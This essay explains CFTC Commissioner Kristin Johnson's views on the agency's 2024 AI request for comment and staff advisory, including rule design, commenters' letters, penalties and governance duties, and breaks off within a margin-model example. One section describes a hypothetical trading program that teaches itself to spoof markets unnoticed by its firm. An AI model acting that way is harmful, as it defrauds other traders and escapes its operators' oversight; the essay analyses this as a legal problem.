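# Kristin N. Johnson on the CFTC's 2024 request for comment and staff advisory on AI

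## Johnson, the CFTC and the two documents of 2024

Kristin N. Johnson is an American legal scholar who served from March 2022 to September 2025 as a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures, options on futures and most swaps. In 2024 the agency's staff published two documents on artificial intelligence. On 25 January they issued a request for comment, with 20 questions for the public about how firms in these markets use AI and what could go wrong. On 5 December they issued a six-page staff advisory to remind firms that their existing legal duties apply whether or not they use AI. Johnson supported both documents but thought the agency might need to go further, and by December she had a list of steps it could take immediately.

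### The regulator and its markets

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil, an interest rate or a stock index. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) defines the main kinds, which are futures, options and swaps. In a futures contract, two parties agree today on the price at which one will buy from the other on a later date. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. In a swap, two parties exchange different streams of payments over a period. An oil futures contract covers 1,000 barrels, so if the price rises from $55 to $60 a barrel, the buyer gains $5,000 and the seller loses the same amount. Neither ever has to own any oil. An airline can use such contracts to protect itself against higher fuel prices, while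 speculators take on the risk in the hope of profit.

Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to administer the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, and after the 2008 financial crisis gave it authority over most of the swaps market. Five commissioners lead the agency, one of them as chair. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The staff work in divisions below the commissioners. Staff wrote both of the 2024 documents, but only the commissioners can adopt a rule.

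CFTC law uses two terms for the firms it covers. *Registered entities* are the market's infrastructure: exchanges, swap execution facilities (electronic platforms for trading swaps), clearinghouses (which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee payment), and databases that hold records of swaps. *Registrants* are the intermediaries and professionals who trade in the market or serve customers, such as swap dealers, futures brokers and the operators of commodity pools (funds that trade derivatives). "Regulated firms" means both groups.

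### Johnson before the request

Johnson came to the agency from law teaching, and had worked on AI in finance for some years before chatbots made it a popular subject. Before teaching, she was an analyst at Goldman Sachs, a corporate lawyer in private practice and an in-house lawyer at JP Morgan, according to *Kristin Johnson*, her faculty page at George Washington University's law school, where she is now a professor. She then held chairs at the law schools of Tulane and Emory. The CFTC's biography, *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, adds that in July 2019 she testified to two task forces of the House of Representatives, one on financial technology and one on AI. She published an article on high-frequency trading in 2017 and another, with Frank Pasquale and Jennifer Chapman, on machine learning and bias in finance in 2019.

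Johnson took office on 30 March 2022. That June, Emory Law (2022) reported that she would oversee the Market Risk Advisory Committee, which advises the commissioners but cannot make rules. The committee's Future of Finance subcommittee later became her main forum for AI inside the agency. Her term closed in September 2025 with a speech at the Brookings Institution in Washington, *Farewell Address Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (Johnson, 2025).

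Johnson's fullest early statement on AI as a commissioner is her Manuel F. Cohen Lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Finance* (Johnson, 2023). The CFTC's event notice, *Commissioner Johnson to Deliver the Manuel F. Cohen Memorial Lecture* (2023), and the published text both date it to 12 October 2023, but the footnotes to her January 2024 statement give 17 October. She argued that AI could make pricing, clearing and compliance faster and cheaper, and that regulators should question such promises carefully before relying on them. She said accountability requires transparency and visibility. She wanted regulation and "sufficiently rigorous evaluation", by audit or some other means, for simple consumer services as well as for the largest exchanges and clearinghouses.

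Two of her cases show what worried her. In one, fraudsters cloned the voice of a company director and persuaded a branch manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million. The other was the "flash crash" of May 2010. The SEC and the CFTC first traced the brief collapse to an algorithm selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, for a single investor. Five years later the CFTC and the Justice Department charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the same market by "spoofing", which meant placing huge sell orders that he intended to cancel and buying at the lower prices they produced. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The episode is a good example of Johnson's point that it is hard to separate the technology from the conduct when an agency has to prove a case. But she did not suggest that the selling algorithm or Sarao's program learned from data, so the flash crash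 is a better argument for closer monitoring of automated trading in general than for rules on AI.

The lecture also uses its central term loosely. Johnson said that, for simplicity, she would call the whole set of techniques "generative AI", a name most people use only for systems that produce text, images or sound. As a result, it is hard to tell which technology some of her claims are about. The first question in the request for comment shows that others had the same problem.

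### The request for comment

CFTC staff wrote the request, but the agency and Johnson listed slightly different offices as its authors. In its press release, the CFTC (2024) named its Office of Technology Innovation and four divisions: Data, Market Participants, Market Oversight, and Clearing and Risk. Johnson (2024), in *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI*, listed the same four divisions but named the Office of the General Counsel instead of the technology office. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 partly prompted the request, and staff took their definition of AI from that order.

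The definition is broad, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. Read literally, it includes a lot of ordinary trading software, and CFTC staff (2024) conceded in the request that a precise boundary between algorithms and AI may be difficult to draw. In Question 1, they therefore asked whether the definition suits these markets and where traders themselves draw that boundary.

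Questions 1 to 8 cover uses of AI. Staff asked how much autonomy firms give AI to identify and place trades, and whether customers learn that AI produced the advice they are reading. Questions 9 to 20 cover risks. On governance, staff asked whether firms keep a human "in the loop" to prevent cascading failures, and on concentration, whether firms buy the components of their AI models from only a few suppliers. Between the two sets of questions, in a remark that foreshadowed the advisory, staff said that AI changes how a firm carries out an activity but not the activity itself, so many of the risks were old ones. Staff thought the complexity and autonomy of some systems did raise new difficulties, especially where nobody can fully explain a model's output.

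Johnson said that her office had contributed many comments, and she quoted some of the questions she said it had added. They covered how to define AI and distinguish it from other automated trading, biases in historical data, whether AI may impede the enforcement of rules against fraud and manipulation, and what checks a firm makes before it adopts another company's AI. The published request contains all of them nearly word for word, but it omits the phrase "both regulatory and to other market participants" from her question on what disclosures firms should make about outside AI suppliers. She also thanked staff for adding a question on harm to competition. This is question 19, and it may have been added late, because the introduction to the half on risk still refers only to "Questions 9 through 18". These details fit her account well, but they don't prove who first proposed each question.

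In the same statement she singled out the risks that concerned her most:

- **Cybersecurity.** She expected threats to grow as bad actors adopt AI.
- **Third-party development.** A firm may depend on a model that it did not build and cannot properly question.
- **Manipulation and fraud.** Trading strategies could get better at evading surveillance, and deepfakes could make scams more convincing.
- **Bias and discrimination.** Models can reproduce or amplify the prejudices in their training data.
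- **Privacy.** Firms should store data securely and use it only for its intended purpose.
- **Governance.** She thought new governance models were likely to be necessary, with human oversight of AI.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. On fraud, Johnson cited Justice Department figures showing that reported losses from cryptocurrency investment scams rose from $907 million in 2021 to $2.57 billion in 2022. Such scams harm the kind of customer the CFTC tries to protect. But the figures include scams of every sort, most of which presumably didn't need AI, so they don't show how much AI has worsened the problem. On bias, her examples were facial recognition and consumer credit scoring, which are outside the derivatives markets. Staff also seem to have been unsure about bias, since they asked the public which uses of AI in CFTC markets carry the greatest risk of it.

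Johnson wrote in January that the comments would let the Commission evaluate the need for formal guidance "and possibly rulemakings", but she did not say that new rules were necessary. Staff gave much the same purpose in the request, though her tone was more impatient. She wrote that regulators "cannot stand still" and might need new tools or methods.

The public had until 24 April 2024 to reply. The CFTC's (2024) online comment file lists 26 items, which is not many for such a broad request. Commenters included the exchange operator Cboe, the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase, the securities industry's main trade association, and public-interest groups such as Better Markets and Public Citizen. The file also includes an entry from the Managed Funds Association dated 3 May, after the deadline.

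### From the lecture to the advisory

- **12 October 2023:** Johnson gives the Cohen Lecture.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **16 November 2023:** CFTC chairman Rostin Behnam announces a staff task force on AI.
- **25 January 2024:** Staff publish the request for comment, and Johnson her statement on it.
- **23 February 2024:** In a speech on the CFTC website, Johnson urges the Commission to survey firms' use of AI, raise penalties for its abuse and work with other regulators.
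- **15 March 2024:** She takes up the "promise and peril" of AI with the Future of Finance subcommittee, in Johnson (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*.
- **24 April 2024:** The comment period closes.
- **5 December 2024:** Staff issue the advisory, and Johnson her second statement.

### The staff advisory and its legal force

The advisory, CFTC Letter No. 24-17, came from the same four divisions as the request. In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, Behnam (2024) said his task force had spent months on it. Staff also drew on the comments on the request. In its press release, the CFTC (2024) described the advisory as a reminder of firms' obligations under the Commodity Exchange Act and its regulations. For each type of regulated firm, staff gave examples of how it might use AI and named duties that would still apply, such as market surveillance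 and protecting customers' money.

CFTC staff (2024) wrote in the advisory's closing paragraph that they did not intend to create enforceable rights or new binding rules, or to amend existing ones. They added that the advisory represents only the views of the four divisions, and not necessarily those of the Commission or any other division. The four do not include the agency's fifth main division, Enforcement, which investigates and prosecutes violations. A firm can therefore learn from the advisory what its supervisors expect, but it gets no assurance about how the enforcement lawyers would treat a case.

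Requests for comment, staff advisories, Commission guidance and rules are easy to confuse. An agency uses a request for comment to gather information. Nobody has to answer, and nobody's duties change. In a staff advisory, staff explain what they expect under existing rules. As Tarbert (2020) told CFTC staff when he was chairman, in *Directive of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert on the Use of Staff Letters*, a firm that departs from an advisory has not necessarily broken the underlying rule. He also told them to leave new policy to rulemaking. Commission guidance carries more weight because the commissioners adopt it and it gives the agency's own view of the law, but it does not bind firms as a rule does. To make a rule, the Commission ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes public comment and votes on a final text. It can then penalise a firm for breaking the rule.

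The AI advisory's label, "CFTC Letter", can mislead. The eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, the online text of the relevant regulation, covers three kinds of formal letter that staff write in response to a request about a particular transaction or activity. Some of these protect the recipient. In a no-action letter, for example, a division promises not to recommend enforcement if the firm goes ahead. Staff did not write the AI advisory in response to such a request, and it contains no such promise.

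The staff advisory of 5 December 2024 left firms in the same practical position as before. Histed, Isaac and Valente write in *CFTC Staff Takes a "Measured First Step" in Artificial Intelligence* that it created no new compliance obligations. The duties it lists were already binding and remained so. A clearinghouse could ignore the advisory without penalty, but it still had to meet the statute's requirements on the safety of its systems, whether or not it used AI.

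Johnson described the advisory slightly more generously than its text supports. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets* (Johnson, 2024), she wrote that "the Commission" had issued it, although staff had disclaimed this. She also credited it with a warning against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating one's use of AI. The six-page advisory contains no such warning, and the closest it comes is a footnote about a separate public notice on AI scams. Her overall verdict was more measured, calling the advisory "an important step" before turning directly to what the Commission should do next.

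CFTC staff wrote that AI was changing quickly and that the changes could lead them to reconsider the advisory, develop further guidance or recommend that the Commission propose new regulations. A recommendation would only have started the process, because the commissioners can reject it.

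## Principles-based, technology-neutral and prescriptive rules

Johnson wanted any CFTC rules on AI to be "principles-based" and "technology neutral". These are different properties, though people in financial regulation often use the two phrases together as if they meant much the same thing. A principles-based rule sets a duty or an outcome and leaves the firm to choose the means, whereas a prescriptive rule specifies the steps, controls or limits the firm must adopt. A technology-neutral rule applies to conduct in the same way whatever technology the firm uses, and its opposite is a rule for one technology, such as AI. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations. The clearinghouse rule paraphrases a real one, and the other three are hypothetical.

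| | Technology-neutral | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Principles-based** | A clearinghouse must identify, measure, monitor and manage its risks. | A firm that trades with AI must be able to explain its model's decisions. |
| **Prescriptive** | A firm must keep its order records for a fixed number of years, in any format. | A firm must test each AI model on two years of market data before using it. |

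The arguments for the two features also differ, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. It can make sense to let firms choose their own methods because they vary in size and business. Leaving specific technology out of a rule can also make sense, since technology goes out of date.

### The SEC's proposal of 2023

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets in shares and bonds, had already proposed much more demanding rules, which CFTC staff cited in their question about conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would require brokers and investment advisers to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they use to interact with investors. A firm would have to eliminate any conflict that put its interests ahead of the investor's, or neutralise the conflict's effect. Disclosing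 the conflict would not be enough, because the SEC thought such disclosures would be too long, too technical and too changeable for investors to follow.

The proposal also covered unintended conflicts of interest. In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm favours a firm's own investment products because it compares their current, lower costs with outdated, higher costs for identical products from competitors.

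SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the proposal. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) rejected her colleagues' claim that it was "intended to be technology neutral". They had defined a "covered technology" as any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs what investors do, which could include a spreadsheet. Only firms using covered technology would face a special review. She also disputed that the proposal was principles-based. Firms could choose how to evaluate their technology, but they would have to consider how it had worked before, how it could work in future and, in most cases, any other foreseeable use. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours for this work at first and 175 hours a year after that.

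Peirce was right that the proposal was not technology-neutral. A human broker who steered a client towards the same product would have faced only the existing duties, under which firms can deal with some conflicts by disclosing them. She was only partly right that it was prescriptive, because the central duty required an outcome and only the procedures around it were detailed. She also argued that existing law was sufficient, and one of the SEC's own examples supports her. In 2022 the SEC had used existing rules to bring and settle a case against Charles Schwab over "no fee" automated portfolios. It alleged that the portfolios held preset amounts of cash because an affiliate earned revenue from it, and that clients did not know this.

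Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, defended the proposal in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* as building on existing legal standards. The agency withdrew it in June 2025 along with more than a dozen other proposals, and any future attempt would need a new proposal. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2025), does not assess the proposal's merits. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how well it would have worked, and its withdrawal is poor evidence that rules of this kind fail. A few months before the withdrawal, at an SEC roundtable on AI, Peirce (2025) was still asking how the agency could write guidance or rules that would not quickly become outdated.

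### Johnson's argument

Johnson made her case for principles in three speeches in the spring of 2024:

1. **Nobody can predict the technology.** Johnson (2024), in *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets*, told the New York City Bar Association on 23 February that a policy confined to machine-learning trading would be too narrow. She wanted one that applied to trading technology "regardless of form".
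2. **The Commodity Exchange Act already works by principles.** On 2 May, Johnson (2024), in *Articulating an Agenda for Regulating AI*, reminded the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee that exchanges, swap execution facilities and clearinghouses must meet "core principles". These are broad statutory duties, and each firm has reasonable discretion over how to meet them unless the Commission adopts something more prescriptive.
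3. **Existing rules already cover many uses of AI.** On 25 April, Johnson (2024), in *Futureproofing Financial Markets*, noted that many firms use AI in risk management, which the CFTC already regulates. In May she gave two examples. Clearinghouses and swap dealers must both run risk-management programmes, whatever software they use.

The first point is a good reason for neutrality, but it has no bearing on how much detail a rule should contain. A five-year deadline for keeping records does not become obsolete when firms change their software. The point about the statute applies only to the market's infrastructure, because core principles do not cover swap dealers, futures brokers or fund operators, who do much of the trading and work under ordinary regulations. Existing rules can cover a use of AI without dealing with it well. A swap dealer must manage the risks of a model that nobody can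 explain, but a general duty to manage risk gives it little guidance on how. Johnson accepted part of this, and said in April that the Commission must make sure existing regulation is "fit for purpose".

In the same April speech, she expected the CFTC to need "new rules tailored to these new technologies" alongside the old ones. A week later, she again called for a technology-neutral approach. She may have meant broad principles written for AI, but those would not be technology-neutral. She never explained which position she would give up if she had to choose.

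Her February speech contains the nearest thing to a draft. She listed six principles, which she planned to explore with a working group of the Market Risk Advisory Committee, and put most of them as questions:

- **Intelligibility.** Can people at the firm understand, explain and replicate the trading results of the technology they use?
- **Risk.** How does the firm manage the technology's risks, and could many firms using similar technology endanger the wider market?
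- **Compliance.** What stops the technology from trading illegally?
- **Oversight.** Do managers understand the technology well enough to supervise it?
- **Market responsibility.** Has important technology become so expensive or hard to obtain that a few firms dominate?
- **Notice and explainability.** When an exchange or other self-regulatory body uses AI to police its members or set the collateral they must post, do those affected get enough notice and understand the reasons?

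Johnson called this, at best, the beginning of an outline, and some of it would be hard to turn into duties. For example, no single firm can be held responsible for the concentration of a whole market. A one-sentence principle requiring intelligibility could restrict a firm more than a page of detailed instructions, because the firm may be unable to replicate the results of a model that keeps learning from new data. The SEC faced the same difficulty and accepted that firms might have to modify opaque systems or stop using them.

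### What the commenters asked for

Four of the letters that the CFTC received on 24 April 2024 show how much the commenters disagreed. The Futures Industry Association (FIA), the industry's main trade body, wrote jointly with two large exchange operators. FIA, CME Group and ICE (2024) asked the CFTC to look at particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole, and to check its existing rules before writing more. Under this approach, if a firm used AI to transcribe phone calls, the CFTC would start from the rules that already apply to that function. They also wanted each firm to control its own governance, including whether to appoint a senior AI officer.

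The CFTC's history gave their view some support. Its record-keeping rules referred to microfiche until 2017, long after firms had stopped using it. In 2015 the agency proposed a rule on automated trading and put considerable effort into defining the term. It gave up in 2020 and adopted a few broad principles on the risks of electronic trading instead. The three organisations expected a definition of AI to be just as troublesome. Johnson quoted their advice about use cases in her May speech and did not object to it.

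The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges and clearinghouses worldwide, was blunter: WFE (2024) saw no need for new regulations, "at least in wholesale markets". It cited the system safeguard rules as an example, under which exchanges and clearinghouses must already control operational risk and keep their automated systems secure and reliable. WFE also wrote that AI informs human action and does not replace it. That is hard to accept, because it had already classed algorithmic trading as AI, and those algorithms execute trades themselves.

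Better Markets, a non-profit founded after the 2008 crisis, wanted the opposite. Better Markets (2024) called for explicit standards, including mandatory testing before launch, ongoing evaluation, and openness with regulators and clients when something goes wrong. It also wanted much heavier sanctions and more money for regulators. These rules would be specific to AI and fairly prescriptive, but Better Markets did not specify in its letter what firms should test for or what result would count as a pass. It also supported the broad definition of AI in President Biden's executive order. If WFE is right that this definition includes all algorithmic trading, the testing requirement would apply to simple programs that firms have run for years. Peirce had made the same complaint about spreadsheets.

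The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a Minneapolis non-profit, made the most specific requests. IATP (2024) wanted outside auditors to have access to firms' data and algorithms, arguing that a yearly internal audit cannot keep up with a model that learns continuously. It wanted the CFTC to distinguish between testing whether a model meets its owner's aims and testing whether it harms anyone else. It also said that disclosing the names of outside AI suppliers would be of little use in a market disruption unless those suppliers had to register with the CFTC and disclose their methods.

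IATP was also sceptical about neutrality. It recalled a commodity trader who had asked, at conferences the CFTC co-sponsored, how cheaper trading helped farm businesses and other hedgers whose systems were too slow to get the positions they needed. Nobody answered him. His point is fair, because a rule that treats all technology alike can still favour whoever can afford the fastest systems.

The sharpest disagreement is over the electronic trading principles of 2020. FIA, CME Group and ICE offered them as the model to follow, while IATP called them "deficient and unenforceable". Neither letter includes evidence of how firms have behaved under the principles since then, which is needed to settle the disagreement.

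Chairman Behnam's position was closer to the industry's. In his statement on the December advisory, he called it "a measured first step" and an example of the CFTC's technology-neutral approach, and said staff would watch for risks that might warrant new policy or regulation. Johnson agreed with him about neutrality, writing the same day that firms' obligations apply however sophisticated their technology is, but she disagreed about how long to wait before adopting new policy or regulation.

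### A program that learns to spoof

Johnson illustrated her compliance principle with an example that is also a good test of these kinds of rules. Suppose a firm trains a program to make as much money as it can. The program learns by trial and error that spoofing is profitable, and begins to place large sell orders that it always cancels. Nobody at the firm asked for this illegal strategy or has noticed it.

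Whether anyone has broken the law depends mainly on *scienter*, the culpable state of mind that an agency must prove in many fraud and manipulation cases. The Commodity Exchange Act's specific ban on spoofing applies to a person who intends to cancel an order before anyone can trade against it. IATP quoted CFTC guidance that reckless trading is not enough to violate the ban. No person at the firm intended to cancel an order, so the firm has probably not spoofed.

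Rule 180.1, which Johnson explained in April, gives the CFTC broader authority. Under the older law on manipulation, the agency had to show that a defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to. In 2010 Congress added a ban on manipulative or deceptive devices, which the Commission put into effect with Rule 180.1, modelled on the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. Under Rule 180.1, recklessness is enough. The Commission considers conduct reckless if it is so careless that it is hard to believe the person did not realise what was going on. A firm that carried on after repeated alerts about its cancelled orders might well meet that standard, though a firm that ran sensible tests and missed the problem probably would not.

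The case of Navinder Singh Sarao, the London trader who manipulated stock-index futures, was much easier because he had put his intentions in writing. As Johnson recounted, he asked his programmers for software that would work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". In an email, he said he wanted to "spoof" the market down when he stood to gain from a fall. The court relied on these messages when it entered the order in which he admitted spoofing and manipulation. Without them, the CFTC would have had to infer his intent from his trading. Courts accept such circumstantial evidence, but with a self-taught program there may be no human intent to infer.

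Johnson took this last point from a draft paper by Michael Barr, Michael Wellman and their co-authors, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* They argue that manipulation law depends on intent, whereas an algorithm that develops by itself has no mental state that anyone can attribute directly to its designer. IATP thought the problem was already serious with ordinary software, and cited a case that ended in a mistrial in 2019 after the defence argued that an algorithm had merely malfunctioned. One mistrial is weak evidence, but the underlying argument seems right, and it is a problem for supporters of technology-neutral rules. The law on spoofing has the same wording for people and programs. Yet if a firm's program discovers that spoofing is profitable and does it, the firm may lack the intent that a person doing the same would have, even though other traders lose the same amount.

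CFTC staff invited trading firms, in Question 13, to describe how they prevent AI-driven strategies from manipulating the market, and asked whether AI might impede enforcement. FIA, CME Group and ICE did not discuss manipulation in their letter. WFE wrote that market abuse is a concern whatever tools people use, which is true but does not help an agency that has to prove intent.

### Heavier penalties and a fraud task force

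Johnson's best-known proposal was to raise penalties for people who intentionally use AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade CFTC rules. In May, she explained the legal basis for this. The Commodity Exchange Act requires a penalty to relate to the gravity of the offence. The CFTC's enforcement manual makes gravity the primary consideration and lists factors such as the scope of the consequences and the effect on customers and market integrity. Johnson argued that a heavier penalty may therefore be appropriate if AI increases the scope, sophistication or potential damage of an offence. She also cited the Justice Department's announcement that it would seek stiffer sentences where the misuse of AI made a crime significantly more dangerous.

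In that form, the proposal is compatible with technology neutrality. A fraudster who cheats 10,000 people with cloned voices would pay more than one who cheats ten by telephone, because the harm is greater. But the CFTC can already impose larger penalties for greater harm, so a new policy would mostly serve as a warning. By December, Johnson was asking for a formal policy of enhanced penalties for fraudsters who use AI. If that means a surcharge for using AI, it is not neutral, since two people who did the same harm would pay different amounts if only one of them used AI. The agency would also need to define AI first, and the industry letters give good reasons to expect that to be difficult.

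Her remark that AI can make fraud and manipulation harder to detect could support a better argument. Suppose the CFTC catches half of all fraudsters and fines each one it catches $1 million. A fraudster then expects to lose $500,000. If AI cuts the share caught to a quarter, the fine has to rise to $2 million to deter people equally. This reasoning would justify a heavier penalty even where the harm is the same, though it also applies to any other way of hiding a fraud.

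Johnson's evidence that penalties were too low is thin. When she wrote in December that bad actors were developing more sophisticated threats with AI, she cited a foreign-exchange fraud case in which the CFTC alleged that the defendants had misrepresented their use of AI, and a court ordered more than $2.8 million in sanctions. She also cited a CFTC warning about fraudsters who exploit public interest in AI. Both concern false claims about AI, which fraudsters can make without using it.

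The AI fraud task force, which Johnson proposed in May and again in December, raises fewer problems. It would change how the CFTC uses its staff without changing anyone's legal duties, so it does not conflict with technology neutrality. Investigators who could understand a model's training records and test results might be better at showing recklessness. Johnson gave few details about who would serve on the task force or what it would do first.

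Neither proposal does much about the program that taught itself to spoof. Johnson limited the heavier penalties to intentional misuse, and the CFTC cannot impose any penalty until it has proved a violation. Heavier penalties could even discourage firms from examining what their programs have learned, because a firm that finds spoofing and lets it continue creates the kind of record that was used against Sarao. The recklessness standard limits this danger only in the more blatant cases.

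Johnson's own compliance principle would work better. If the Commission made it a rule, firms would need controls to stop their software from spoofing, and the agency could penalise a firm for lacking them without proving intent. The SEC similarly proposed in 2023 to make firms address conflicts of interest whether or not they had created them intentionally. The risk-management rules that Johnson cited partly serve this purpose for clearinghouses and swap dealers, but Sarao was neither. Her December list of immediate steps included the penalties and the task force, but no duty to have such controls.

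## What regulated firms are expected to do about governance and risk

CFTC staff dealt briefly with controls in their advisory of 5 December 2024. They expected regulated firms to assess the risks of using AI and to update their policies, procedures, controls and systems "as appropriate". A firm should also check that any AI it adopts complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC rules, as it would for any other material change to its systems. This applies to AI a firm buys as well as AI it builds. Staff warned that their list of relevant duties was incomplete and not a compliance checklist. The duties come from older rules, which differ by type of firm.

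### Exchanges, swap execution facilities and data repositories

Staff thought an exchange might use AI to predict trades so it could reserve computing capacity and send out trade messages faster. The exchange would still have to run a competitive, open and efficient market that protects price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what a contract is worth. A forecast of incoming orders would also be valuable to traders, but staff did not discuss who might be allowed to see it.

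Exchanges and swap execution facilities might also use AI to catch abuses such as front-running (trading ahead of a customer's order) and wash trading (sham trades in which nobody takes on real risk). CFTC staff reminded them to keep enough compliance staff and resources to review audit trails and monitor trading in real time. Histed and colleagues took this to mean that AI is no substitute for adequate staffing. That reading may be too strong, because the duty is to have sufficient staff and resources, and an exchange with better software could argue that it now needs fewer people.

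For the AI systems themselves, staff pointed exchanges, swap execution facilities and swap data repositories to seven categories of risk in which they must already have controls:

- enterprise risk management and governance
- information security
- business continuity and disaster recovery
- capacity and performance planning
- systems operations
- systems development and quality assurance
- physical security and environmental controls

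These firms must also give staff timely advance notice of material planned changes to automated systems that may affect reliability, security or capacity. It is unclear how this applies to a model that keeps learning, because the firm may have planned the learning but not any particular change in the model's behaviour. Staff gave no example of an AI update that would require notice.

### Clearinghouses

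Staff wrote that they "expect" exchanges to follow generally accepted standards when developing and running AI systems, but that clearinghouses "must" do so. They did not name a standard for either, although in January they had asked whether firms used the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Staff expected some clearinghouses to use AI to detect cyber intrusions and to check or update old code. A clearinghouse that does this must still meet the core principles on collateral, risk management and system safeguards, even if another company supplies the AI. Staff could cite an explicit rule for this, Regulation 39.18(d)(2), under which a clearinghouse remains responsible for work it outsources. A clearinghouse must also give prompt advance notice of material changes to its systems and its risk analysis programme.

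A clearinghouse might also use AI to check whether its members follow its rules, or offer them a chatbot that answers questions. Staff noted that such a chatbot may have access to members' information. But the duties staff listed under this heading concern who may become a member and how much credit risk each member poses. They have little to do with the risk that a chatbot reveals one member's positions to another. A reminder of the general duty to keep systems secure would have been more useful.

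The last example is settlement, when the parties pay what they owe. AI could find errors in the data beforehand or identify failed trades. The clearinghouse would still have to complete settlement on time and limit its exposure to the banks that handle the payments.

### Swap dealers, futures brokers and fund operators

Staff gave registrants three main examples. A swap dealer that uses AI to help collect margin, the collateral that protects one party if the other defaults, must confirm that the system performs adequately. A commodity pool operator that uses generative AI to update a disclosure document or prepare account statements remains responsible for their contents. A futures broker that uses AI to track customers' money must still keep that money separate from its own.

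### What Johnson wanted from governance

In January 2024 Johnson called human oversight of AI models "essential", and wanted the people doing it to have a mandate to consider values such as equity, justice and transparency. She also quoted at length from a 2021 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which recommended that regulators consider requiring firms to make designated senior managers responsible for the development, testing, deployment, monitoring and control of AI. Firms would document who was accountable for what, and a suitably senior person or group with the relevant skills would approve a system before its first use and before any substantial update.

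The sign-off is probably the most useful part of the recommendation. Someone who has to sign off on a model has good reason to learn how it works, and an investigator later knows whom to ask. Johnson quoted the recommendation with approval but did not propose a CFTC rule to adopt it.

In March, Johnson told the Future of Finance subcommittee that several financial regulators and standard-setters agreed on five matters: governance, explainability, data controls, measures against bias, and testing and monitoring. She considered testing and monitoring the foundation, because a firm cannot explain a model or protect against its biases without them. In her April speech on "futureproofing", *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel* (Johnson, 2024), she repeated the five and called for "documented lines of accountability".

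Some of Johnson's quotations seem to show weaker agreement. In April, she supported her point about accountability by citing the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. But the passage she quoted recommends monitoring AI so that oversight keeps up with risks to the financial system, and doesn't mention who inside a firm should answer for a model. The IOSCO report supports her point much better.

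The CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee published a report with five recommendations on 2 May 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Reviewing 2024 CFTC AI Initiatives and Looking Ahead*, the committee defined responsible AI as including fairness, robustness, transparency, explainability and privacy. CFTC staff had already asked about most of these ideas in January, and they cited the report in their advisory as an example of material they had reviewed.

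| What staff asked in January | What Johnson said | What staff wrote in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Question 7:** How do firms track AI, assign accountability for it and audit it? | Firms need documented lines of accountability. | Firms should assess the risks and update controls as appropriate. |
| **Question 9:** Have firms put senior managers in charge of AI, and a human "in the loop"? | Human oversight is essential. She quoted IOSCO on designated senior managers. | Existing governance duties continue. No named executive or human in the loop. |
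| **Question 11:** How do firms manage models they cannot explain? | Firms should consider explainability when they manage model risk. | Nothing specific. |
| **Question 12:** How do firms select training data and control its quality? | Firms need controls on data quality, security and privacy. | Information security duties continue. Nothing on training data. |
| **Question 15:** How do firms find and reduce bias? | Firms need proper design, testing and controls. | Nothing specific. |
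| **Question 18:** What checks do firms make on outside AI suppliers, and what should they disclose? | Firms should do due diligence. She quoted IOSCO on contracts and monitoring. | Firms remain responsible. No list of checks or new disclosures. |

The advisory therefore creates no AI-specific duty to address explainability or bias, or to make a particular executive responsible. An exchange could reasonably address explainability under governance or quality assurance, two of the advisory's seven categories, but it could also read the whole advisory and conclude that CFTC staff had not asked it to do so.

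Without creating a new rule, staff could also have included the warning against "AI washing" that Johnson wrongly credited to them. For instance, they could have pointed out that a pool operator must not exaggerate its use of AI in the disclosure documents staff had just discussed. Johnson described the advisory more accurately in the summer of 2025, in *Remarks Of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson At George Washington University*. She discussed AI washing separately and said that one of the advisory's main lessons was that firms must comply with the law whatever technology they use.

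### A margin model that asks for too little

An invented example shows what the existing rules require when an AI model makes an error. A swap dealer buys an AI model from a software vendor to calculate initial margin, the collateral that covers possible future losses if the other party defaults. On Monday the dealer agrees to a set of swaps with a hedge fund, with no clearinghouse between them. The model calculates that the fund owes $44 million of initial margin, but the rules require $50 million. The model underestimates how far prices can move because the vendor calibrated it only on years when markets were calm. On Tuesday the fund hands over the $44 million the dealer asked for.

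For simplicity, the example assumes that the dealer is subject to the CFTC's margin rules rather than a banking regulator's, and that the fund trades enough swaps for the initial margin rules to apply. The last assumption is that the dealer's and fund's corporate groups have already used up a separate allowance, also $50 million, on other swaps. This allowance lets a dealer's group leave up to that much exposure to a counterparty's group without initial margin (Federal Register, 2016).

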